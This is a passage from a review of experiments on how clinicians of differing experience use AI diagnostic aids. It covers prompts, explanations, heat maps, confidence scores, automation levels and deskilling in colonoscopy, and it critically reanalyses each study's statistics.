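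| Readers | Without CAD | CAD on request | Scores averaged by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall improvement with CAD on request was significant (p = 0.012). Average reading time barely changed, at 85.9 seconds per case with CAD and 84.7 seconds without it, though the radiologists slowed down by about three seconds, a small but significant difference.

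The non-radiologists gained 14 points and the radiologists gained four. A t-test on the nine readers' individual gains gives a p-value of about 0.06, so this difference could be due to chance, but it is large enough to take seriously. The two groups were equally accurate without CAD, so lack of skill doesn't explain the difference. The radiologists may have given the program too little weight. The formula would have helped them more than their own use of CAD did, whereas the non-radiologists did better than the formula.

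Showing marks only on request hid about half of the program's 546 false marks from the average reader, but it hid some correct marks too. On average, readers neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 areas where the program had correctly marked a cancer. Radiologists missed more of these areas (6.5 on average) than non-radiologists (3.8), who asked for help more often. Help on request can improve a reader's judgement of an area that already looks suspicious, but it can't draw attention to a cancer the reader hasn't noticed.

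The later experiment compared help on request with automatic prompts, which appear without the reader asking. According to Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms. Without CAD, they scored an average of 0.57 on a measure similar to AUC that also requires finding the right location. Automatic prompts did not change this score, but help on request raised it significantly, to 0.62. The researchers suggest that readers did better because false marks no longer appeared in unexpected places. The suspicion scores may also have helped, so the improvement may not be due to the request alone.

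The more experienced readers gained little or nothing because they were already better without CAD. The two experiments suggest that less experienced readers can benefit greatly from a workflow that makes them look first and ask questions. This counts against the assumption that beginners always need a finished answer, although neither experiment gave them one for comparison.

### Correcting the software's intermediate results

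The clearest example of a workflow with correctable intermediate results is a program that Gu, Liang and colleagues (2021) built in *xPath* for grading meningiomas, which are tumours in the lining of the brain. The grade helps determine whether a patient needs radiotherapy as well as surgery. Pathologists use World Health Organization rules to work it out from several criteria, such as the number of dividing cells in a given area.

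The program, also called xPath, first suggests a grade and shows which criterion contributed most to it. When the pathologist selects a criterion, the program shows the pieces of tissue it based its result on. The pathologist can approve or decline each piece of evidence, mark it as uncertain, or override the result for the whole criterion. The program then updates the grade. For example, the program gave one pathologist a count of 19 dividing cells. The pathologist found five more and raised the grade, since 20 in the area examined are enough for the highest grade.

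Twelve pathologists and trainees tested xPath against an ordinary image viewer with no AI. They graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with xPath and 7 of 12 with the viewer. Gu and colleagues conclude that xPath made the pathologists more accurate, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12 for this difference. Even this p-value is too low, because the test treats cases graded by the same person as independent.

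Checking the evidence also took time. Participants spent an average of 7 minutes and 13 seconds on each case with xPath, 77 seconds longer than with the viewer. They still felt that xPath required less effort, and all 12 preferred it. As with the veterinary radiologists, users' impressions of the work didn't match the time it took, but this time they liked the slower workflow.

The three mistakes participants made with xPath show a limitation of correctable steps. In each case, they focused on the evidence xPath had found, and they overlooked features it had missed. One participant said, "I got caught up in looking at the boxes." A pathologist can easily reject a cell that xPath has wrongly marked as dividing. But to find a dividing cell that xPath has missed, the pathologist has to search the rest of the slide, and the displayed evidence may make this seem unnecessary.

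The experiment doesn't show that the steps themselves improved accuracy, because the ordinary viewer lacked both the AI and the chance to correct it. Either could have produced the improvement. Testing the steps would require comparing xPath with a version that gave only the final grade. The participants were eight residents, two fellows (specialists in further training) and two fully qualified pathologists, but Gu and colleagues do not report their accuracy by experience. None of the studies described here compares correctable intermediate results with a finished diagnosis from the same AI, let alone for experts and novices separately.

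### When the software fills in the steps

A study outside diagnosis gives more evidence that people overlook what software leaves out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians, most of them senior medical students, had to find each medical term in patients' notes and match it to one of more than 400,000 concepts. In one stage, a program suggested concepts only after a clinician had highlighted a term. In the next, some clinicians received notes in which the program had already found and labelled many of the terms, and they could accept, change or reject each suggestion.

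The clinicians used the suggestions well when they had chosen the term themselves. They searched for other concepts only 17% of the time when the list contained the right one, but more than 80% of the time when the normal version of the program had not found it. They did worse when the researchers removed a right answer that the program would normally have found, searching 73% of the time and often settling for a poor match.

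Clinicians became less thorough when the program had filled in labels beforehand. They marked only 58% of the terms the program had left for them, compared with 74% for clinicians who had no labels filled in. Only three clinicians worked without prefilled labels, but comparing clinicians with their own earlier work gives a similar result. The share of these terms that they found fell by 12 percentage points from the previous stage for those who received labels and rose by four points for the others.

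The clinicians did not notice this change. All those who received the labels said they made the remaining terms easier to find. They also thought the labels saved a lot of time, but this depended on whether the labels were correct. Choosing a concept took about five seconds with a correct label and seven with no label, but an incorrect label made it about five seconds slower than having no label. The typical clinician left 17% of the incorrect labels unchanged.

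Participants may take more care when making a diagnosis than when labelling notes, because a patient's health depends on the result. The format may matter too. The prefilled chest X-ray template, which made novices more accurate, listed the same eight items every time, so readers knew what to check. With a pathology slide or a patient's notes, the user has to decide what else to look for. Prefilling some of the answers may be riskier in such open-ended tasks.

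The loss of thoroughness did not depend measurably on how accurate the clinicians had been in the first stage. This is the study's closest test of task expertise, and it gives no reason to think skilled users are immune. But most participants were students and none were senior specialists, so the study provides little evidence about experienced clinicians. Levy and colleagues suggest hiding the program's labels until someone has gone through the notes without them, then having a second person add any terms the first missed. This would combine correctable suggestions with a commit-first workflow, but they did not test it.

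## How should results and reasons be shown to users of different experience?

Two programs that follow the same workflow and reach the same diagnosis can influence doctors differently because of what they show on the screen. One may show only the diagnosis, while another adds its reasons, sources, confidence or a mark on the image. Any of these additions might persuade clinicians to accept correct advice more often, but they make reliance more appropriate only if clinicians don't also accept more of the software's mistakes. Some may only make clinicians feel more confident.

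### Reasoning in steps or a list of possibilities

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three forms of written advice in a study of 101 US radiologists. GPT-4 produced the advice for 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. A third saw "chain-of-thought" text, which worked through the case step by step to one diagnosis. The rest had no AI advice. The radiologists could not correct the model's steps, so even the third group received a finished answer with reasons rather than a stepwise workflow.

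| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Reasoning in steps | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how adherence varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

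Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning in steps did significantly better than those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of diagnoses. But they also received more accurate advice, because asking a model to reason in steps can change its answer. GPT-4 was right in 16 cases when it reasoned in steps, 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first item. The one extra correct case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points by which the first group outscored the single-diagnosis group. The three extra cases could account for its whole 9.7-point lead over the list group.

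Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, radiologists still did best with the steps. They then kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, which the reported percentages suggest was eight of the 20. In those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with the steps, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis, and the steps had no significant benefit. Spitzer and colleagues note that this second check leaves out cases in which the advice made a larger difference.

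The paper concludes that seeing the model's reasoning helps radiologists catch its errors, but its figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only a diagnosis. The main difference was that they accepted more of the correct advice when they saw the reasoning.

The list did badly on both counts. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down, but radiologists still tended to choose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others. Lists may work better with newer models that put the right answer first more often.

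The results were similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field, and for specialists reading cases from their own area. But the participants had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, so the experiment doesn't show how students would react. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations did the most harm to lay people when the AI was wrong. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital would not have learned that the list was the worst by asking them which they liked.

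### Sources beside the answer

A language model can also cite documents to support its answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of texts, such as guidelines and case reports, and gives the model relevant passages to use in its answer. Doctors can check the answer against the cited passages, which may be genuine and relevant but still not support it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with 46 dermatology physicians, only three of them residents. Each physician answered 16 written questions, then saw the system's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

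When the physicians were wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and it was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad than the participants in the ear-infection experiment, who followed both about equally often. But both rates depended heavily on how the physicians judged the sources:

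| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted the system's correct answer | Kept their own correct answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Giving weight to apparent support was reasonable, because the system was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters saw a supporting source and on 66% of the others. The danger is the few wrong answers that seem well supported, because physicians resisted those least.

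This doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because no group saw the same answers without sources. A physician who already found an answer plausible may also have read its sources generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. A developer could reduce the risk by checking that the passage supports the answer before showing the citation. Experience alone is unlikely to solve the problem, since 20 of the 46 physicians had practised for at least ten years after residency.

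### Marks and heat maps on the image

An annotation on an X-ray shows the doctor where to look. A radiologist may need only the words "left-sided pneumothorax", but an annotation could help a doctor who understands those words and still struggles to find the faint line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Some of the advice came with an annotation on the image. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI or to a radiologist. They excluded two cases from the analysis, one because the X-ray was normal and the other because a technical fault removed the annotation.

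With annotations, the non-radiologists were 5.7% more accurate (p = 0.042) and the radiologists 3.4% more accurate (p = 0.12). The paper's title reflects that only the first gain was significant, but that doesn't mean the two gains differed. Judging from the p-values, a gap this large would arise by chance about half the time even if annotations helped both groups equally. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and annotations seemed to help them on the hardest X-ray. The experiment supports giving annotations to non-radiologists, but it doesn't show that radiologists should go without them.

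All the advice was correct, so following it without checking it would have produced a perfect score. Annotations may have helped the non-radiologists see the abnormality for themselves, or may just have made the advice more convincing. The non-radiologists did rate annotated advice as better, by 0.24 points out of 7. Neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses.

By contrast, labelling the same advice as "AI" did raise radiologists' confidence by 0.32 points, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy (p = 0.155). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* mistakenly attributes the accuracy gains from the annotations to the label.

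A heat map is a less precise kind of mark. The usual method, Grad-CAM, colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a neural network's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with an AI's ratings, and with ratings and heat maps. To test the heat maps alongside wrong advice, they had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category.

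When the radiologists saw altered AI ratings before making their own decision, they followed 36% of them without heat maps and 18% with heat maps. The reduction was about the same when they saw the AI's rating after an initial reading. The least experienced readers improved most, from 42% to 20%, while the most experienced went from 30% to about 17%.

This looks like a real improvement in appropriate reliance, but it may have other explanations. The heat-map session came last, at least two months after the first. By then the readers had seen the images twice and may have learned to distrust the ratings. The researchers also created the errors by changing the ratings. If they left the heat maps unchanged, a map would still have reflected the AI's original assessment and might have revealed the error. A real error would affect both the map and the rating. In the skin experiment, where the AI's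 errors were real, heat maps did not protect lay participants.

### Confidence figures on an ultrasound screen

Many programs show a confidence score with their results. The score is useful if the program is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the results it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Clinicians can then check the low-confidence results more carefully. A score that is too high discourages them from checking results that need it.

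Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, studied BiTNet, a program that classifies ultrasound images of the biliary tract (which includes the bile ducts and gallbladder) as normal or as one of 14 abnormalities. It shows its confidence alongside its three most likely answers, a heat map, and its estimate of the angle from which the operator took the image. Eleven doctors at a Thai hospital read 150 images with the program and without it, four weeks apart. They were five general practitioners, two residents, two radiologists who specialise in the liver and bile ducts, and two other radiologists.

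To learn which elements influenced the doctors without running the many sessions needed to test every combination, the researchers recorded whether each doctor's answer matched BiTNet's and used regression to relate matches to what was on the screen. The odds of a match were 2.9 times as high when BiTNet's confidence was above 50%. At that ratio, a doctor who agreed with half the low-confidence suggestions would agree with about three-quarters of the high-confidence ones. A correct guess at the viewing angle raised the odds by a factor of 1.35.

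The heat map seemed to matter even more. The odds of a match were 13 times as high when it covered the right area as when it covered the wrong one. The printed confidence interval, 2.9 to 3.8, should contain this figure but doesn't, so there must be a misprint, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

A larger problem is that these numbers don't measure how the confidence figure and heat map influenced doctors. BiTNet is likely to report high confidence and highlight the right area when an image is clear. Doctors also find clear images easier, so they would agree with the program more often on these images even without either element on the screen. To isolate the effect of the confidence figure, researchers would have to show doctors the same image and suggestion with different figures.

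BiTNet improved doctors' accuracy, but when its first suggestion was wrong, their odds of giving that same wrong answer were 3.9 times as high with the program as without it. Experience did not significantly affect how often their answers matched BiTNet's wrong suggestions (p = 0.18), although the odds for the two liver and bile duct specialists were about half those for the general practitioners. In interviews, doctors said the program made them more confident when it agreed with them, and such agreement is reassuring even when both have made the same mistake.

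Clinicians may not want results expressed as probabilities. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians worked through complex cases with language models and commented on possible interfaces. They disliked probabilistic language and wanted visual layouts that matched their own way of thinking, rather than blocks of text. When they used a chatbot, they often scanned its answer for one detail that confirmed what they thought and then moved on. Even an accurate confidence figure may therefore do little good if it appears inside a paragraph.

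### Fixed or explorable explanations

Software can give its reasons in a fixed summary or let the user explore them. Exploring gives the user an active part, as a stepwise workflow does, but the user only questions the model and doesn't correct it. If experts want to inspect the software's reasoning and novices want an answer, experts should benefit most from exploring.

In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) tested a fixed and an explorable interface for predicting the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The fixed interface listed the factors that most influenced the patient's predicted risk, with a short clinical interpretation. The explorable interface let users examine the prediction interactively in several ways. Seventeen clinicians,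 including six physicians and seven nurses or paramedics, assessed three patients with each interface, and one prediction in each set of three was wrong.

The clinicians found the fixed summary easier to use (86 against 71 out of 100), and it took them less time and effort. Accuracy was almost identical, at 72.5% with the fixed summary and 74.5% with the explorable one, a difference of one decision out of 51. But the averages hide a possible difference between users:

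| Clinicians | Resisted the wrong prediction: fixed summary | Resisted the wrong prediction: explorable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| With intensive-care experience | 86% | 86% |
| Less experienced | 50% | 20% |

These percentages imply groups of seven and ten people. Six of the seven experienced clinicians resisted the error with each interface, while the number of less experienced participants who resisted it fell from five of ten to two with the explorable interface. Fredriksdotter and colleagues did not test this drop for significance. Even if three people did worse with the explorable interface and nobody did better, the p-value would be 0.25. Experience may also have overlapped with profession, since the sample mixed doctors, nurses and others.

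The result is still a useful warning, because the clinicians' average confidence rose after they saw the AI's prediction in the explorable interface, with no matching gain in accuracy. Someone who spends several minutes examining a prediction may feel they have checked it, even if they lack the knowledge to find the fault. This resembles the customisation bias that Ziadeh and Knoche describe.

The experiment doesn't support giving experts the explorable version to improve accuracy either, because they resisted the wrong prediction just as often with the fixed summary. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple default with interactive features available on request, which several participants had proposed. The clinicians Rahdari and colleagues interviewed disliked layered and nested screens, so optional details might work better if they opened beside the summary rather than on a separate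 screen.

### The tone of advice

The same diagnosis can be worded as an instruction ("This is malignant; do a biopsy") or a suggestion ("This may be malignant; consider a biopsy"). Firm wording might help a hesitant junior clinician accept good advice, but a senior might find it presumptuous and reject the advice. In breast imaging, Francisco Calisto and colleagues tried assertive wording for juniors and suggestive wording for seniors.

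In *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis*, a summary of the work on his blog, FMCalisto (2023) reports that 52 clinicians compared this software with a conventional version. They were faster and more accurate with the adapted version, especially the novices, and they trusted it more. The summary gives no figures for these gains.

Better explanations, rather than tone, could have produced the whole gain, because the adapted software changed both its explanations and its wording to suit the clinician's experience. To show that matching tone to experience matters, the researchers would also need results for juniors who received the suggestive wording and seniors who received the assertive wording, since one tone might be better for everybody.

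The reported results also don't distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. Greater trust is good only when it is warranted, and juniors are often the users least able to tell when it is. If firm wording makes them follow all advice more readily, they will be more accurate in a test where the software is mostly right, but they will also be more likely to follow its wrong advice.

Changing clinicians' attitudes to AI before they start may have less effect. The mammography pilot *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* gave four groups different messages meant to influence their attitude to AI, and found no significant difference between the groups.

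### What to show to whom

For less experienced users, the best-supported choice is to mark the location of each finding on the image. The doctor with the child's forearm X-ray should see the fracture line and the measured angle on the bone itself, not only the words "displaced fracture". The evidence comes from a fairly large experiment in which the software never made a mistake, so developers should test their own annotations on cases their software gets wrong.

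Experienced users can have the same annotations. If a language model writes their advice, one diagnosis with its reasoning is a better choice than five ranked possibilities. The case for adding reasoning to a single diagnosis is weaker, because the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received slightly more accurate advice.

A short fixed summary is a sensible starting point for both novices and experts because clinicians found it quicker and easier to use. The claim that explorable explanations make novices easier to mislead is based on only ten people, and the claim that heat maps protect radiologists from wrong advice is based on six. This is too little evidence to justify separate screens for novices and experts. There is even less evidence that matching the tone to seniority improves safety, and juniors are better off without assertive wording until someone tests it on cases where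 the software is wrong.

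## Should novices and experts get different amounts of automation?

A hospital has to decide how much of each diagnosis the software does on its own, even if everyone sees the same screen. It could use one design for everyone, let users choose, set the level by role or measured skill, or vary it from case to case. The choice is difficult partly because a design that makes people check the software more can also make their diagnoses worse.

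### When checking helps

Suppose the software is right with probability a. The user corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share o of its correct results. The user's final accuracy is

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

The first term covers the correct results the user keeps, and the second covers the errors the user corrects. A user who accepted every result would have an accuracy of a, so checking improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than a·o.

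The table applies this to 1,000 cases with software that is right 90% of the time. All the numbers are invented.

| User and design | c | o | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, finished diagnosis | 0.20 | 0.02 | 20 | 18 | 0.902 |
| Novice, stepwise design | 0.35 | 0.08 | 35 | 72 | 0.863 |
| Expert, stepwise design | 0.70 | 0.03 | 70 | 27 | 0.943 |

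The steps help the novice catch more errors, but they also give the novice more chances to overturn correct results. When the software is right nine times out of ten, checking improves accuracy only if the share of errors the user corrects (c) is more than nine times the share of correct results they overturn (o). Checking becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If the software is right 75% of the time, c must be more than three times o, and if it is right 99% of the time, c must be more than 99 times o. This novice would do better with steps than with a finished diagnosis only if the software were right less than about 71% of the time.

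Specialists can fail this test too. In the prostate experiment, the radiologists who used the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but in medicine some mistakes are often more harmful than others. A novice who is shown the steps corrects 15 more errors than one who is shown the finished diagnosis, but also spoils 54 more correct results. That could be worthwhile if the 15 errors were missed cancers and the 54 spoiled results meant second scans for healthy people. A department should therefore do the calculation separately for missed disease and for false alarms.

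### One design for everyone

A single design is easier to test, teach and monitor than several. Doctors who move between departments don't have to relearn it, and the hospital can pool its data on mistakes. The hospital also doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert.

But a single design may suit neither novices nor experts. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI, experts wanted brief signals that could quickly support or challenge their judgement. Detailed explanations could slow them down, while brief ones could leave trainees with too little guidance. A short summary with optional details would solve much of this problem without changing the level of automation. A more serious problem is that one level of automation can't be the most accurate for both the novice and the expert if their values of c and o differ as much as in the table.

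### Letting users choose

Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) worked with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Kenya and Denmark on three versions of a program for chest X-rays. In *It depends*, they recommend letting users choose what the program does, which findings it looks for, the confidence threshold for reporting one, and how it marks the image.

The radiologists' reasons often had little to do with seniority, so a setting based on job title would not account for them. One wanted the program to put urgent cases first when 100 X-rays were waiting, but saw little use for this with only five. The same radiologist said Fridays were for clearing the list, because few doctors work at the weekend, and thought a lower threshold could help find critical cases in time. Another would accept more false alarms for a collapsed lung, which may need immediate treatment, than for fibrosis.

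Experience also mattered, but not in the way the reported pattern predicts. Senior radiologists, who read a chest X-ray in a minute or two, didn't want to review a list of obvious findings. They wanted a safety net, such as software that reads their finished report and points out anything they missed. One junior wanted to form an opinion first, then compare it with the AI's and examine any disagreement critically. Zając and colleagues conclude that long explanations could teach juniors but would burden seniors. However, all four juniors worked at one Danish hospital, while seven of the nine seniors worked in Kenya, so some of the contrast may come from their workplaces. The study also didn't measure whether anyone's preferred settings improved their diagnoses.

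The main danger of letting clinicians choose their level of automation is that novices may choose full automation, so the people least able to notice errors would do the least checking. This objection is complicated by the formula's result that the invented novice is more accurate with the finished diagnosis. But the novice still misses 80 of the software's 100 errors, so it matters a great deal whether anyone else sees the case. A senior colleague had to approve most of the juniors' reports at the sites Zając and colleagues studied, but a novice working alone at night may not have that review.

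Users may also be unable to predict the effects of their choices. Radiologists found the certainty thresholds arbitrary, even after the researchers added an estimate of how many false alarms each setting would cause. Some wanted to try the settings on real cases first. Employers might also make the choice for them. A senior radiologist in Kenya expected that a private hospital worried about lawsuits would insist on setting the software "to catch it all", although this would irritate some radiologists.

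Letting users choose is easiest to justify for settings like the order of the queue or the shape of a mark. Convenience is a poor basis for deciding whether a result needs checking, because that decision affects the patient more than it affects the user's comfort.

### Matching automation to role or skill

Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, propose a framework that matches the quality of a model to the expertise of its users:

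| Users | Error-prone model | High-performing model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Experts train the model | Experts supervise the model or let it work alone |
| Non-experts | Several people's judgements are combined | Users rely on the model |

They consider supervision by non-experts problematic, because a person who can't judge the advice can't usefully approve it. As a model improves, they expect people to move from supervising it to working with it as a partner, then to enter a "zone of uncertainty" in which nobody is sure whether the person or the model is better, and finally to let the model work alone with light monitoring. They also warn that experts who choose when to overrule a good model may make results worse, since these experts may not know when their own judgement is better. In the formula, their a·o may exceed their (1 − a)c.

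The framework is an argument rather than an experimental result. It is also least specific in the zone of uncertainty, and Chignell and colleagues think many healthcare applications are in or near that zone.

In *Experience-dependent integration of a commercial AI system with C-TIRADS*, Ding, Li and Zhang (2026) tested a version of this idea on 389 thyroid nodules. C-TIRADS is a Chinese scale for how suspicious a nodule looks on ultrasound. A senior group of three sonographers with over ten years' experience and a junior group of three with under five years' experience each agreed on a category for every nodule. Before using AI, the senior group was right for about 88% of the nodules and the junior group for about 80%.

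The researchers then compared two ways of using the AI's verdict. A mandatory rule moved each nodule one category up or down, as the AI indicated. A flexible rule let the group reconsider and choose whether to change the category. The mandatory rule improved the juniors' accuracy, but the flexible rule helped them little. The seniors' accuracy improved with the flexible rule, and they got no significant overall benefit from the mandatory one. This is what one would expect if the seniors could tell the AI's good advice from bad and the juniors could not.

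The mandatory rule is far from full automation. Nodules in category 4B or above counted as suspicious, so moving a nodule one category could change the verdict only if the sonographers had put it in 4A or 4B. In effect, the AI decided the borderline cases and the juniors decided the rest. This may support novices better than either giving them a finished answer or leaving them completely free to override it. But each group gave one joint answer per nodule, so the study compares a single junior team with a single senior team. Ding and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

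A rule based on role can also misjudge individuals, as a Norwegian trial of AI for detecting polyps in the bowel illustrates. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted those who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies as experienced. The measure was the share of examinations in which an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

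| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Range among individuals before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 22–46% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 12–37% |

The AI significantly raised polyp detection only in the inexperienced group, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees and early-career endoscopists first. But that group already found polyps more often than the experienced group without AI, and the lowest individual rate belonged to an experienced endoscopist. Differences between the groups' patients may explain some of this, and inexperienced endoscopists may overestimate polyp size. Even so, a hospital that assigned settings by experience alone could easily misjudge which endoscopists need help.

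### Changing the setting with the case

The level of automation could depend on the work instead of the clinician's experience. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) argues that it should depend on how ready each task is to be automated. A doctor might let software measure a bone but not choose the treatment. Within one task, the software could help only with the cases where it is useful.

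Tong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence Decision Aids to Reduce Workload and Enhance Efficiency*, gave junior and senior radiologists different amounts of AI help with thyroid ultrasound. They first identified the kinds of nodule on which AI significantly improved diagnosis, in a test with ten radiologists and 1,754 images. Six other radiologists then read 300 new images with AI throughout, and read them again at least four weeks later with AI only for those kinds of nodule. The kinds differed for juniors and seniors, so in the second reading seniors read about 54% of the images without AI and juniors about 26%.

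The three seniors together saved about 14 minutes, or 6.5% of their time, while the three juniors took about eight minutes longer. Sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly for any reader, although specificity fell slightly for five of the six and rose for none. The method of choosing cases could also overlook a rare kind of nodule that AI helps diagnose, because with so few images the improvement might not reach statistical significance.

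Software could also automatically withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 US clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination, or none. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's estimates for all three conditions. For the other group, the program withheld its wrong estimates and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

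The table covers the conditions for which the program's estimate was wrong, plus a few correct estimates that the researchers withheld to make the test more realistic:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Conditions left untreated | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's estimate | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

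The last two columns are shares of the conditions that patients had and of those they did not have. Withholding the estimates eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many conditions as when they saw wrong advice. The rise in missed conditions from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. The conditions that the program displayed may also have come to mind more easily. In this illness, leaving a patient untreated may do more harm than treating one unnecessarily.

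A real program would probably do worse, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Real software can only estimate when it is wrong, and it will assign high confidence to some of its errors.

The effect also varied with the user. Wrong estimates reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter, and by 10 among doctors. Withholding the estimates restored 13 points for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants but two for the doctors. When the program deferred, the share of conditions missed rose by two points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 among those who hadn't. The experienced users were also older and more often doctors, and the researchers didn't test these subgroup differences for significance. Still, familiarity with such software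 may matter here as much as diagnostic skill.

Another possibility is to assign cases by experience. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes radiologists' suggestion that AI could send X-rays with findings to seniors and apparently normal ones to juniors for confirmation. This would make good use of the seniors' time, but any disease the AI missed would go to the readers least likely to notice it.

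### Loss of skill

Automation might reduce experts' skill or prevent novices from acquiring it. The comparison so far leaves this out because it assumes that a user's skill is fixed. Chignell and colleagues likewise draw human ability as a nearly flat line while the model improves.

The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6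 to 10.5).

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, but too few were found to rule out a meaningful fall.

The timing makes it hard to blame the software alone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may instead have changed their habits, for example by starting to wait for the software's marks. In a letter replying to the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite research in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image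 when they used AI.

In another letter published under the study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job. This shift is harmless while the software works, but dangerous when it fails or is unavailable. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

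Later results are more reassuring but also inconclusive. In the Norwegian trial, neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the periods before and after AI, but the confidence intervals allow for a fall of about five percentage points in both. The trial also measured performance after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Any loss might fade once doctors have to search for themselves again.

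In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, endoscopists' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". But a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the same endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could also have contributed.

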